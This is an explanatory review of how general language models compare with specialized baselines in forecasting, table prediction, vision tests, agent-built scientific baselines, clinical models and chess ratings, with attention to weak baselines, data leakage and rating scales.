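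Further tests gave similar results. Tan and colleagues reset CALF's language model to random values, erasing what it had learned from text, and then trained it on the time series. This version came first in eight of 16 comparisons among four versions of CALF. The version that kept its text pretraining and was also trained on the time series came first in three. They also trained models on only a tenth of the data, where knowledge from pretraining should help most. Time-LLM did about as well with LLaMA as without it, and CALF did worse with GPT-2 than without it in 12 of 14 comparisons.

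A ranking of models could not have shown this. Tan and colleagues describe all three systems as state of the art, and a high rank shows that a system works as a whole. But each system also rescales its inputs and has a trained input stage and a trained final layer, any of which could be responsible for its rank. To test what one component contributes, researchers can remove it and hold the rest fixed, as Wong and colleagues did when they trained scGPT without its pretraining.

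Removing a component shows only that it was unnecessary in a particular system on particular tasks, and GPT-2 and the original LLaMA are now very old models. Tan and colleagues say they aren't claiming that language models will never be useful for time series. They see more promise in tasks that combine numbers with text, but none of their 13 datasets combines the two.

### Pretrained forecasters

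Since then, much of the progress has come from foundation models such as Google's TimesFM and Amazon's Chronos, which are pretrained on time series instead of text and so are not language models. They forecast a new series from its history without further training, whereas ARIMA has to be fitted to each series.

The best pretrained forecasting models now beat the baselines on public benchmarks. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports that three pretrained models each had a lower overall error than every statistical or neural baseline listed on GIFT-Eval, a collection of 97 forecasting tasks. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compares six pretrained models with four older methods on 30 datasets. It uses the mean absolute scaled error, which divides a method's average error by the error that a naive rule makes on the past data, so lower is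 better. The best version of Chronos averaged 0.88, compared with 1.41 for the naive rule and 1.64 for ARIMA. However, a few datasets dominate these averages, and one pretrained model, Lag-Llama, averaged 1.53, which is worse than the naive rule.

The choice of older method matters a lot in such comparisons. Of the four, ARIMA was best on 11 datasets, the naive rule on seven, and exponential smoothing and boosted trees on six each. A study that used only ARIMA would therefore have a weak baseline on the other 19 of the 30 datasets. *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* concludes that a pretrained model has to beat the best of several methods that take little compute.

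Another problem with public benchmarks is that pretrained models may already have seen the data. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, cite an audit of 401 datasets used to evaluate such models, which found that only about 6% had never appeared in any model's pretraining data. Ebrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by generating 7,200 new series from nine known formulas, at four lengths each, and forecasting the next 12 steps. They compared TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, with classical methods that choose their settings automatically.

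TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 combinations of formula and length, and a classical method had the lowest in the other 20. Against automatic ARIMA, the strongest classical method, TimesFM-3 won 11 statistically significant comparisons and lost nine.

TimesFM-3 was more dependable, though. Its error was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method, while automatic ARIMA's reached 2.22 times. ARIMA did worst on series that covered only two seasonal cycles, because the software then ignored the seasons. With four or more cycles of one seasonal formula, ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3, although Ebrahim and colleagues had told the classical methods how long the cycle was. Pretrained forecasters are not dependable in general, since four others had worst-case errors between 2.18 and 3.06 times that of the best method. TimesFM-3 was also less dependable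 in longer forecasts.

One of the nine formulas simulates sales of a spare part that customers rarely order, with zero sales in about 70% of periods. TimesFM-3 had 22% to 26% less error on it than the best general-purpose classical method. But forecasting zero for every period beat every serious method, including TimesFM-3, because the error measure favors forecasts of the typical value, which here is zero. A shop that followed either TimesFM-3 or the zero forecast would keep running out of stock. Without the zero forecast for comparison, TimesFM-3's lead over the classical method would have looked like skill.

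Ebrahim and colleagues also tested TimesFM-3 on real data. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, it was level with the entries ranked fifth to seventh and behind the top four. On 101 economic series observed after the models' documented training data ended, it was statistically level with the classical methods. The best pretrained forecasters now win on broad benchmarks and are a good choice for series with short histories, but a well-chosen classical method can still match or beat them.

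### Reading tables

In a typical table task, each row describes a case, such as a loan applicant, and the goal is to predict one column, such as whether the applicant repaid. Boosted decision trees were the standard choice for years. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, describes how a pretrained model caught up with them.

That rival, TabPFN, contains no language model. Its developers pretrained it on many artificial tables. It takes the completed rows and the new rows as a single input and fills in the missing answers without further training. Rezaee reports that it outperforms boosted trees on small datasets, and that it matched systems that automatically select and tune other methods while running 230 times as fast from start to finish.

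TabPFN's successors handle larger tables, but boosted trees are still useful baselines. In tests on 142 datasets, pretrained table models were strongest on small and medium tables whose new rows resembled the old ones, so an evaluator with a small table can no longer assume that boosted trees are the strongest baseline. When the new rows came from a later period or from groups absent from the training data, trees and other deep models were competitive or better.

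TabLLM turns each table row into text, such as "The age is 42. The job is nurse", and uses a language model to predict the answer. The model's prior knowledge of ages and jobs helps when there are only a few labeled examples, but tree-based methods perform better beyond about eight.

Tabula-8B, a language model trained on tables, reportedly beat boosted trees and TabPFN by 5 to 15 percentage points when few examples were available. Other researchers then trained the same underlying language model to follow instructions, using no tables, and it reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's average accuracy. They also found that some test data had leaked into Tabula-8B's training data.

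The 92.2% is a share of Tabula-8B's total accuracy, including what guessing would achieve. Suppose Tabula-8B scored 70% and guessing scored 50%. The other model would then score about 64.5%, which is 5.5 points below Tabula-8B and 14.5 points above chance, compared with Tabula-8B's 20. Training on tables may have helped somewhat, but the leak makes it hard to say how much of the improvement was real.

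### A review of nine data types

In a review published in August 2026, Rezaee examined whether language models can replace specialized models for tables, time series, networks, images, molecules, computer code, knowledge graphs, three-dimensional scans and proteins. Rezaee found that language models are competitive in certain conditions, but found no evidence that they can generally replace specialized models.

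Language models do comparatively well on knowledge graphs, which store facts as links such as "Paris – capital of – France". SimKGC, a system that uses a language model to fill in missing links, outperformed specialized methods that use only the pattern of links. However, SimKGC also had written descriptions of the people, places and relations involved. Its result is a good reason to use it when such descriptions exist, but doesn't show that a language model is better at working out the structure of the graph, because the specialized methods didn't have the descriptions.

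Language models also do well on spatial problems that have already been converted into symbols. On artificial mazes and maps, models given the layout as text did better than models given it as an image. In chemistry, a model trained on 1.1 billion molecules written as strings of characters beat specialized graph networks on several tasks. Because that model was trained on chemical formulas, its success is weak evidence about general chatbots.

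Rezaee, who screened the papers alone, reports that the database search recovered 145 of 169 papers already known to be relevant, or about 86%. Following up citations recovered some papers that the search had missed. On a sample of 240 records, the screening rule agreed with an independent rater 77% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Rezaee estimates that the rule wrongly discarded about 6% of the eligible records. A bigger limitation is that 88% of the 43 studies that matter most to the conclusions did not make clear whether test data had leaked into training.

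The review also wrongly states that shuffling a time series barely changed the predictions of the systems that Tan and colleagues tested. Shuffling the whole input raised errors by 50% to 118% on the two datasets reported. Removing the language model barely changed the size of this effect.

### The vision test BLINK

A second mistake concerns missing baselines. Rezaee lists 15 benchmarks and marks five as having no specialized baseline. One of the five is BLINK, a set of 3,807 multiple-choice questions about images, for which the review lists only a human score. But Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BLINK*, did test specialized vision systems, on six of the 14 tasks:

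| Task | Guessing | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro | Specialized system | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same point in two photographs | 25.0% | 33.7% | 42.4% | 96.5% | 99.6% |
| Say which point is closer | 50.0% | 59.7% | 40.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Say which way the camera moved | 50.0% | 55.6% | 44.4% | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| Match similar parts of different objects | 25.0% | 28.8% | 26.6% | 71.2% | 94.6% |
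| Pick out the real photograph | 25.0% | 34.1% | 50.8% | 68.9% | 100.0% |
| Say which surface is darker | 33.3% | 38.8% | 45.5% | 77.6% | 99.6% |

The paper omits specialized baselines only from its main results, which compare the general models with guessing and with people. GPT-4V averaged 51.26% there, against 38.09% for guessing and 95.70% for humans. The paper also reports that existing specialized software came close to human performance on three of the six tasks. This contradicts Fu and colleagues' remark that the tasks are "extremely hard for existing machinery", though a reader who saw only the main results might agree with it.

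GPT-4V and Gemini Pro are long out of date, so their scores don't show how well current models perform. Fu and colleagues also report no results from specialized systems for the other eight tasks, and each specialized system handles only one or two kinds of question.

### Doing a computation or calling a tool

Suppose someone gives a chatbot five years of monthly sales figures and asks for next year's. The language model might write out a forecast itself, or it might write a short program that runs ARIMA and report the result. The two answers could be equally accurate, but the first is evidence that the language model can forecast. The second is evidence that it can choose and operate a forecasting tool, and much of the accuracy comes from ARIMA.

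Rezaee considers the second ability the main area of growth. MLE-STAR, for example, is an agent that finds existing machine learning models, tests which parts of a solution matter most and improves them. It earned medals in 64% of the data science competitions its developers tested it on. This skill is useful and makes up much of a data scientist's job. The agent's predictions still come from the specialized models it builds, so it doesn't make such models obsolete.

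A language model that forecasts by itself needs a different baseline from an agent that runs forecasting software. Evaluators should compare the model with ARIMA. If an agent runs ARIMA, a tie with ARIMA is unsurprising, so evaluators should compare the agent with a simple script or an ordinary user running the same software. Rezaee points out that evaluations of such agents mostly report only the final score, which doesn't show how much the agent contributed beyond the tool.

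The distinction also affects estimates of uplift, for example from agents that operate biology software. As with the plant app, the amount of uplift depends on whether the user could already run the tool. If not, most of what the tool can do may count as uplift, even if the language model does none of the specialized computation.

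## Thirty-six published deep learning results against automatically built simple models

Researchers usually recheck a field's baselines because they already suspect a problem, so the results on gene perturbation and forecasting don't show how common weak baselines are. A broader survey takes a lot of expert labor. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) carried one out for fluid equations in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. They found 76 articles claiming that machine learning solved such equations more efficiently than standard numerical methods, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline.

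A common mistake was to time the new method against a very accurate run of the standard one. The standard method also runs faster at lower accuracy, so this kind of comparison could make it appear "orders of magnitude faster than itself". McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, which beat the machine learning method in seven. They could do this because they knew which numerical method suits which equation, and few reviewers know that for every paper they receive.

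Ellington and colleagues tested whether a language model could take over the work of building simple baselines in many fields. They had one build baselines for 36 published deep learning results, then measured what share of the deep model's improvement over a trivial predictor each baseline recovered. This share is the baseline's simple baseline strength.

### How the agent worked

The tasks come from open-access articles published between January 2024 and September 2026 in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, half of them in *Nature Communications*. They include predicting how well a substance dissolves, how tightly a drug binds to a protein and how strong a composite material is. AI agents looked for the prediction task closest to each article's main claim, and the researchers checked that each choice was appropriate.

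Claude Opus 5, a general language model made by Anthropic, then worked as an agent. In each attempt it read a description of the task, wrote one program and ran it once. The program had 30 minutes and four processor cores, with no graphics processor or internet access. Ellington and colleagues also ruled out pretrained weights, because a pretrained model might already have seen the test cases, and they withheld the test answers from the agent. They made five independent attempts at each task and took the median of those that produced usable predictions.

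Of the 180 attempts, 157 succeeded and 23 ended in program errors, nearly all of them ordinary bugs. Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean 85.7%. The baseline matched or beat the published score on 12 tasks, recovered at least half of the improvement on another 18, and recovered less than half on the remaining six. Those six tasks pull the mean below the median. Counting the failed attempts as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median unchanged.

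### One task in detail

One of the 12 matched results concerns artificial hands. In *Spiking neural network decoders of finger forces from high-density intramuscular microelectrode arrays*, Baracat, Grison and colleagues (2026) used electrodes placed in the forearm muscles of two men to predict how hard each finger was pressing. Their model was a spiking neural network, whose units exchange brief pulses as nerve cells do. Errors are in percentage points of a person's maximum force.

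The trivial predictor's error was 5.59 and the spiking network's was 1.95. The agent's baseline had a strength of 1.01, which corresponds to an error of about 1.91:

> (1.91 − 5.59) ÷ (1.95 − 5.59) = −3.68 ÷ −3.64 = 1.01

Baracat and colleagues already knew this. Their paper included a linear regression with errors of 1.73 for one man and 2.13 for the other, against 1.78 and 2.12 for the network, and they did not claim that the network was more accurate. They wanted a method that needs little memory and power and works despite lost signals. When they deleted half of the pulses from the first man's data, the regression's error rose to 3.53 and the network's to 2.81.

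The network's saving in computation is less certain because it depends on the hardware. The network needed about 64,000 operations on hardware that does nothing until a pulse arrives, compared with 1.39 million for the regression. On other hardware, it needed up to 2.8 million, twice as many as the regression.

A strength of 1.01 therefore means accuracy is no reason to prefer this network, but it doesn't refute the paper. The same may be true of other papers among the 12. Ellington and colleagues acknowledge that a deep model with a matching score may still be easier to interpret or give more scientific insight.

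### Where the baselines failed

The six weak results came from predicting how strongly molecules stick to a catalyst, how mutations change a gene's activity, where in the cell a protein ends up, whether two strands of DNA bind, and the energies of molecules (two tasks). In all six, the agent received raw sequences, text strings describing structures, or atomic coordinates.

A likely reason is that whoever made a table of measurements has already chosen what matters, whereas a program given a raw sequence has to find the useful patterns itself, which deep networks are good at. This can't be the whole explanation, because the baselines scored near 100% on several tasks with the same kinds of input, including the structure of RNA and the energies of carbon chains. Bugs also played a part. All six tasks had at least one failed attempt, and two of the six medians are based on only two attempts.

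The restrictions on the agent may also have affected its scores. Some of the published models, such as Nicheformer, are foundation models trained on far more data than the agent had. Ellington and colleagues tested longer time limits and repeated revision on a separate set of nine tasks. A single attempt averaged 88% with either a 30-minute or a 150-minute limit. Letting the agent revise its program over ten rounds raised the average to 92%, and five hours of revisions raised it to 96%. With only nine tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant, and the agents that could revise also saw fuller documentation. Still, a low score in the main experiment reflects only one quick attempt, and a specialist with a week might build a much stronger baseline.

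### Withholding the data

Claude may have seen some of these papers or datasets during its own training. If it remembered the test answers, its baselines would be worthless as a comparison. Ellington and colleagues checked what it relied on by removing information step by step, again on nine tasks:

| What the agent received | Median strength |
|---|---|
| Full paper and all training data | 88% |
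| Abstract and all training data | 83% |
| All training data, no text from the paper | 82% |
| Abstract and half of the training data | 80% |
| Abstract and a tenth of the training data | 62% |
| Abstract and test inputs, no training data | 17% |
| Abstract only | 0% |

Only the last two rows differ significantly from the first. Reading the paper helped the agent little, but it did far worse without the training data. An agent that had memorized the answers should have kept scoring well without that data, so the baselines evidently learned from the data they were given. Claude may still have remembered which methods suit which problems, as any experienced analyst would.

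On the finger-force task, the result depended heavily on one instruction in the task's usual documentation, which is to fit a separate model for each person and each direction of movement. In these experiments the agent did not get that documentation, and its strength on the task fell from 101% to 15%, even though it had the full paper and all the training data. A careless analyst could easily have reported the 15% version as "the simple baseline", which would have made the spiking network look like a breakthrough.

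### Objections to the headline result

Many of the baselines were not simple. The prompt asked for "a reasonable baseline model", and of the 157 usable programs, 47 used PyTorch, a neural network library, and another 85 used boosted decision trees. The result therefore shows that a standard method, built in one attempt and run on an ordinary processor, usually came close to the published score, but not that deep learning was unnecessary. That is still a problem for a paper that credits its score to a new network design.

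The agent could also read the published score in the documentation for at least 23 of the 36 tasks. This was of limited use, because the score doesn't reveal the test answers and the agent had only one submission, so it could not keep adjusting its program until it reached the score. An audit found no published scores in the programs, apart from a coincidental match in a table of amino acid properties. Four of the 36 tasks were also among the nine in the experiment on withheld data, where the agent did not read the documentation. It scored about the same as before on three of them. The exception was the finger-force task, whose documentation contained a useful instruction.

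The choice of tasks is a more serious limitation. Ellington and colleagues could use only studies that had released their data, and they stopped at the first set that covered enough fields and journals, so their results don't show that a third of all deep learning papers fail to beat a simple baseline. They also limited the tasks to those with less than about 10 GB of data and excluded generative models, such as those that produce new molecules. Deep learning tends to have its largest advantages on very large datasets and on generation, so the sample probably favors the simple methods.

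Some of the comparisons were also inexact. Where the original division into training and test data was unavailable, the agents reconstructed it as best they could, and an easier division would raise the baseline's score. For 13 tasks, the published score summarizes several divisions, while the baseline's score comes from one. These errors can easily turn a narrow loss into a narrow win, so the count of 12 is uncertain. They affect the median less, because it would fall far only if many tasks had errors in the baseline's favor. Ellington and colleagues took the deep models' scores from the original papers, whose researchers may have had far more time and computing power than the agents, which would favor the deep models.

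Even an exact strength of 95% can mean different things on different tasks. For the energies of carbon chains, the trivial predictor's error was 11.2 and the deep model's was 0.254. A baseline with a strength of 95% would have an error of about 0.80, more than three times the deep model's, and a chemist might find it useless. For the reaction rates of enzymes, the deep model explained only about a fifth of the variation, so even a baseline that matched it would predict poorly.

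### What a near-tie is worth

When two models predict about equally well, their other properties decide which one is more useful. *Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about medicine. Complex models are expensive to set up, and clinicians have trouble checking how they reach a prediction. They also need large, varied datasets, but patient records are scattered among institutions. Wolfrath and colleagues therefore count a baseline as strong only if a practitioner can directly understand how it works, it is tuned for the task, and the evaluation includes a measure of clinical usefulness.

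They reexamined five published studies and built their own baselines for four. These baselines mainly used logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a patient and converts the total into a probability. The table gives three of the comparisons. Each score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Prediction | Complex model | Logistic regression |
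|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, at hospitals not used in training | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Death within 90 days of stomach cancer surgery | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Death after a positive COVID-19 test | about 0.70 | about 0.83 |

The fourth comparison involved predicting the result of a COVID-19 test from symptoms and a few other facts. Logistic regression and boosted trees performed almost identically. The original study had reported no baseline.

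The heart disease study reported 96% accuracy for a transformer trained on data from 303 patients. Wolfrath and colleagues rebuilt the transformer and got 90%, compared with 87% for logistic regression. If they kept the original split, the test set held only about 30 patients, so the gap is one patient. At the other hospitals, logistic regression was more accurate (74% compared with 70%) and identified more of the people with heart disease, but it also raised more false alarms.

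The surgery study has a chance baseline that is easy to overlook. The complex model was 84% accurate and logistic regression 81%. But only 8.8% of the patients died, so a rule that predicts survival for everyone would be 91.2% accurate without identifying anyone at risk. Logistic regression identified 47% of the patients who died, and the complex model 43%.

The fifth study was a competition to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The winning model scored 0.868 on the ranking measure in its developers' own tests, but the top five teams' models all had negative scores for clinical usefulness at a new hospital. Wolfrath and colleagues couldn't test a simple model there because the hospital's data were not public, so the study supports their warning about measures but not their preference for simple models.

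Five studies are a small sample, and some of the complex models were re-creations. Wolfrath and colleagues also accept that images and text often need more advanced methods. Their argument requires only that researchers report the simple alternative, so that a hospital can decide whether two extra points of performance justify using a model its doctors can't check.

By this standard, the baselines in Ellington and colleagues' experiment offer only some of the benefits of simplicity. They take little time and compute to build and run. But a doctor can't read a boosted tree model with hundreds of trees as easily as a list of weights, and having an agent write a neural network in half an hour doesn't make it easier to audit. The baselines also needed plenty of data, since their median strength fell to 62% with a tenth of the training rows. A hospital that needs to audit its model should ask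 for a baseline that is easy to audit, even if it scores a little lower.

### Small gains and broad models

A small gain can matter when many people depend on the result. If a screening program tests a million people, half a percentage point more accuracy means 5,000 more correct results. Small improvements can also accumulate as researchers build on each other's methods. Researchers still need to report a baseline, because without one nobody can tell whether a gain is small or large.

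A general model can also take on a new task without anyone designing a new tool, an advantage that a comparison on one task cannot measure. Rezaee considers this the one real structural advantage of working through language, though each prediction takes far more compute. Most of the 36 deep models have little of this advantage because they are themselves specialized. A network that predicts finger forces can't also predict how well a substance dissolves. The advantage applies to models such as Claude, and to some extent to foundation models that serve a whole field.

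The value of a general model's breadth depends on how often a task comes up. Suppose, with invented prices, that a specialized tool costs $500 to build and $0.001 per prediction, while a general model costs nothing to set up and $0.05 per prediction. The tool becomes cheaper after 500 ÷ (0.05 − 0.001), or about 10,200 predictions. A laboratory with 200 samples should use the general model even if it is slightly less accurate, while a company with a million samples should build the tool.

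Some developers go further and argue that breadth makes a model better at specialized tasks. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large scientific model with Biology-Instruction, a specialized model trained on the same underlying data. The general model scored 78.14 on predicting how brightly proteins fluoresce and 72.70 on classifying enzymes, while the specialized model scored 2.57 and 19.79. But the general model was larger and trained on a more fluently worded version of the data, so breadth may not be the cause. The score of 2.57 also suggests that the specialized model had hardly learned to predict fluorescence, so beating it is weak evidence that the general model would beat a well-tuned tool made for that task.

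### General models as toolmakers

A general model built the specialized tools in Ellington and colleagues' experiment, so the results are evidence of that model's skill as much as of the strength of simple methods.

Google researchers have taken this approach further in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025). They built ERA, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score on a task. ERA keeps a branching record of the versions, so when one line of changes stops helping, it can return to an earlier version and try something else.

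One test required combining measurements of single cells from different laboratories, removing differences caused by the laboratories while keeping the biological ones. Of the 87 methods that ERA produced, 40 beat every published method on a public leaderboard. The best scored 14% higher than the previous leader, partly because it combined two existing methods. Aygün and colleagues had ERA improve its programs on a separate dataset so that it could not tune them to the leaderboard's data.

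The baseline for ERA's forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions was the official US ensemble, which combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams. ERA's average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the ensemble. That test used a season that was already over, but Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, report that Google's forecasts have since ranked at or near the top of public leaderboards for flu, COVID-19 and RSV, another respiratory virus. These comparisons are more convincing than many in the field because the baselines were strong specialized methods, maintained by people who wanted them to perform well.

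Agents have more trouble building large models. In *AutoScientists* (2026), a team of agents built working models for all 24 tasks in a biomedical benchmark, but medical imaging remained the hardest area because each imaging task requires training a larger model.

An agent that builds tools needs its own baseline, as does an agent that runs forecasting software. Programs such as AutoGluon and TPOT automatically chose and tuned prediction methods before language model agents existed. Ellington and colleagues point out that such programs usually need a person to set up each new kind of task, but they did not run one for comparison. Such a program might have done as well as Claude on tasks that arrive as a neat table.

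Cheap toolmaking also changes how much a general model's breadth is worth. If an agent could build the $500 tool for $5, the tool would become cheaper than the general model after about 100 predictions instead of 10,200. Cheap toolmaking also weakens a common excuse for leaving out a narrow baseline, that no specialized tool exists for the task. If the task has training data and a clear score, an evaluator can ask the general model to build the tool, then test whether the model's own answers are better than the tool's.

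## Chess: random opponents, other language models and chess engines

Language models have played chess against opponents that move at random, against one another, and against chess engines, which are programs built only to play chess. The strongest engine, Stockfish, is free to download, so evaluators don't have to build a narrow baseline for chess.

### What a rating means

Chess players express strength as an Elo rating. The gap between two ratings predicts how many points each player will score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

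> expected score per game = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

A player with a 400-point rating lead has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10⁻¹), or about 0.91 points per game.

The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so players rated 1,200 and 800 have the same expected scores against each other as players rated 2,800 and 2,400. Games within a closed group therefore show only how far apart its members are. To measure how good they are, some of them have to play opponents of known strength. The websites chess.com and Lichess, the international federation FIDE and the ranking lists for engines each have their own scale, and the *LLM Chess Leaderboard* warns that ratings from different player pools are not comparable.

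### Random moves

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had each language model play 30 games as Black against a program that picks a legal move at random. On its turn, a model could view the board, get a list of legal moves, or make a move. It could not write or run programs. It lost if it failed three times to give a valid reply, or used ten exchanges without moving. A game that reached 100 moves was a draw.

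Some of the models were "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These are the average results:

| How the game ended | 15 reasoning models | 29 other models |
|---|---|---|
| Model checkmated the random player | 45.4% | 0.7% |
| Draw | 30.2% | 24.6% |
| Random player checkmated the model | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| Model made too many invalid replies or never moved | 24.4% | 71.9% |

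The table leaves out more than ten other models that lost every game. The random player rarely won by checkmate. Most of the losses came from illegal moves, badly formatted replies and similar errors, so this part of the test mainly measured whether a model could follow instructions for a whole game.

Draws were failures of chess skill. GPT-4o won one game, lost two and drew 27, so it could rarely beat an opponent that gives its pieces away. Only OpenAI's o3, at its medium effort setting, won all 30 games.

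The results also depended on how the models received information. The smaller o4-mini, at low effort, scored 73.3% in the standard set-up, counting draws as half. When Kolasani and colleagues put the board and the legal moves in the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move, it scored 96.7% against the same opponent. Removing the list of legal moves hurt some models much more than others. Grok 3 Mini fell from 63.3% to 36.7%, and o4-mini from 95.0% to 86.7%.

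### An engine with adjustable strength

Games against the random player cannot show which models are stronger when they all win nearly every time. Kolasani and colleagues therefore had several of the best reasoning models play Dragon 1, an engine with 25 skill levels. Level 1 corresponds to a rating of about 250 on chess.com, and each further level adds 125 points.

The strongest model they tested this way was o3 at low effort, rated 758. The average chess.com user is rated 611, former world champion Magnus Carlsen 2839, and the random player −122. All the other models that played Dragon were rated below the average user.

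o3's overall rating was 758, but its results were uneven. It scored 71.9% against level 5, which is rated 750, and that result alone would suggest a rating above 900. Against level 10 it scored 3.0%. For the overall estimate to be as low as 758, o3 must have scored lower against the weakest levels than the formula predicts. This may be partly because Kolasani and colleagues included games that failed for technical reasons such as timeouts.

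### A tournament for language models only

In August 2025, Google's data science platform Kaggle held a three-day chess knockout to open its Game Arena, where AI models play games against each other. The eight entrants were language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. According to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, each match lasted up to four games. The models worked from text alone. They had no software to check their moves and no tools, so they could not run a chess engine or write one.

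OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. The BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* called the event a contest "to crown the best artificial intelligence (AI) chess player", although it noted that no computers designed for chess took part. Chess.com had announced in *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) that Kaggle's ranking would let everyone see "which AI is the best at chess".

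The tournament winner, o3, was also the strongest of the eight models. Three short matches are weak evidence of that, and a Chess.com writer quoted by the BBC had thought Grok was by far the strongest player until the last day. But Kaggle also ran more than 40 matches between each pair of models, mostly off camera. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that o3 ranked first in those matches too, with Grok second.

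The result doesn't show how well o3 plays. Carlsen estimated o3's rating at around 1,200 and Grok's at about 800, according to The Independent's *Grok vs OpenAI*. A 400-point gap predicts a score of about 3.6 out of 4, close to what happened, but ratings of 2,800 and 2,400 would predict the same score. People who watched the games could tell that the play was at the lower level. Grok repeatedly lost its queen, and The Spectator called the quality of play "woeful", while noting that most games at least ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

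When Google launched the Game Arena in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, it acknowledged that specialized engines "would beat every frontier model without a doubt". So the winner was the best of eight general models, not the best AI chess player.

Estimates of o3's strength vary a lot:

| Rating of o3 | Basis |
|---|---|
| 758 | Games against Dragon, on the chess.com scale, at low effort (2025) |
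| About 1200 | Carlsen's judgment (August 2025) |
| 1334 | Hobbyist leaderboard on the Lichess scale (late 2026) |
| 1686 | Kaggle's estimate of an equivalent human rating (August 2025) |

The two tests use different rating scales, effort settings and rules for illegal moves, so a gap between o3's rating of 1686 and another model's rating from *LLM CHESS* would reflect differences between the tests as well as between the models.

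### Full-strength engines

Chess engines, the real narrow baseline, are far stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that two leading engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, were rated 3652 and 3444 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists on April 19, 2026. Both search many possible continuations before they move.

A chess program can also beat language models without search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a Google DeepMind network that rates each legal move from the current position and plays the highest-rated one, without looking further ahead. The network learned from Stockfish's evaluations of positions in human games and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games on Lichess. It is a transformer, like the models behind chatbots, and has only 270 million parameters, which is small for a language model. The transformer design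 therefore doesn't explain the poor play of the 2025 language models, which, unlike DeepMind's network, were not trained specifically for chess.

### How the models of 2026 play

Language models have improved quickly. In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess ranking, well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. That is good evidence of progress, but the announcement did not compare the models with a chess engine or a human player.

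A hobbyist leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, does include engines with fixed ratings. The models receive the position and earlier moves as text and have to reply with a move. The leaderboard is undated, but lists models released up to November 2026. These are some of its entries:

| Player | Released | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos, an engine | – | 2357 | fixed | – |
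| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium effort | February 2026 | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | November 2026 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| Maia-1900, an engine | – | 1816 | fixed | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 |
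| Maia-1100, an engine | – | 1628 | fixed | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |
| Random player | – | 400 | fixed | – |

These samples are too small to rank the top models reliably, but they show that the best language models now play like strong club players. The leaderboard puts Gemini 4 Carbon at roughly 2132 on FIDE's scale. *ChessArena* (Liu et al., July 2026) found that none of 13 language models could beat Maia-1100, one of a family of engines that imitate human players of a given strength, and that some lost to an opponent that played random moves. Newer models have surpassed that result.

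Language models have not overtaken Stockfish. Stockfish's rating is about 1,400 points above Gemini 4 Carbon's, but the ratings come from different scales, so the true gap is unknown. Even if the different scales exaggerate the gap by 600 points, Gemini would still score less than one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

### When a model can use an engine

Models could not run programs in any of these tests. A model that could call Stockfish would play about as well as Stockfish, and the test would show only that it can operate an engine. Similarly, an agent that runs ARIMA shows that it can operate forecasting software.

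Queen, a chess model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026, combines a chess network with a small language model. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), the network, which comes from Leela Chess Zero, reads the board, and the language model turns the network's output into a move and an explanation. Queen is rated 2697, far above any language model in the table, but the Leela network alone is rated 2987. The language model alone is rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. So Queen's strength comes from the chess network, and adding the language model weakens its play. The language model adds explanations in words, which Leela cannot give, and a fair test of Queen would judge those explanations.

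Language models can also be tested on writing a program that plays a game. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gave language models an hour each to program a bot for the strategy game StarCraft. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against three of the strongest human-written bots. This tests programming, and human-written bots are a suitable narrow baseline for it.

### Is the engine beside the point?

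Kolasani and colleagues say they use chess as a testbed for reasoning and for following instructions, so they would not be troubled that Stockfish beats every model they tested. They accept that their set-up differs from normal chess, and they gave models the list of legal moves because many could barely play without it. Google likewise describes games as a signal of "general problem-solving intelligence". If the aim is to study a general model's reasoning in unfamiliar positions, a specialized program's better score is irrelevant.

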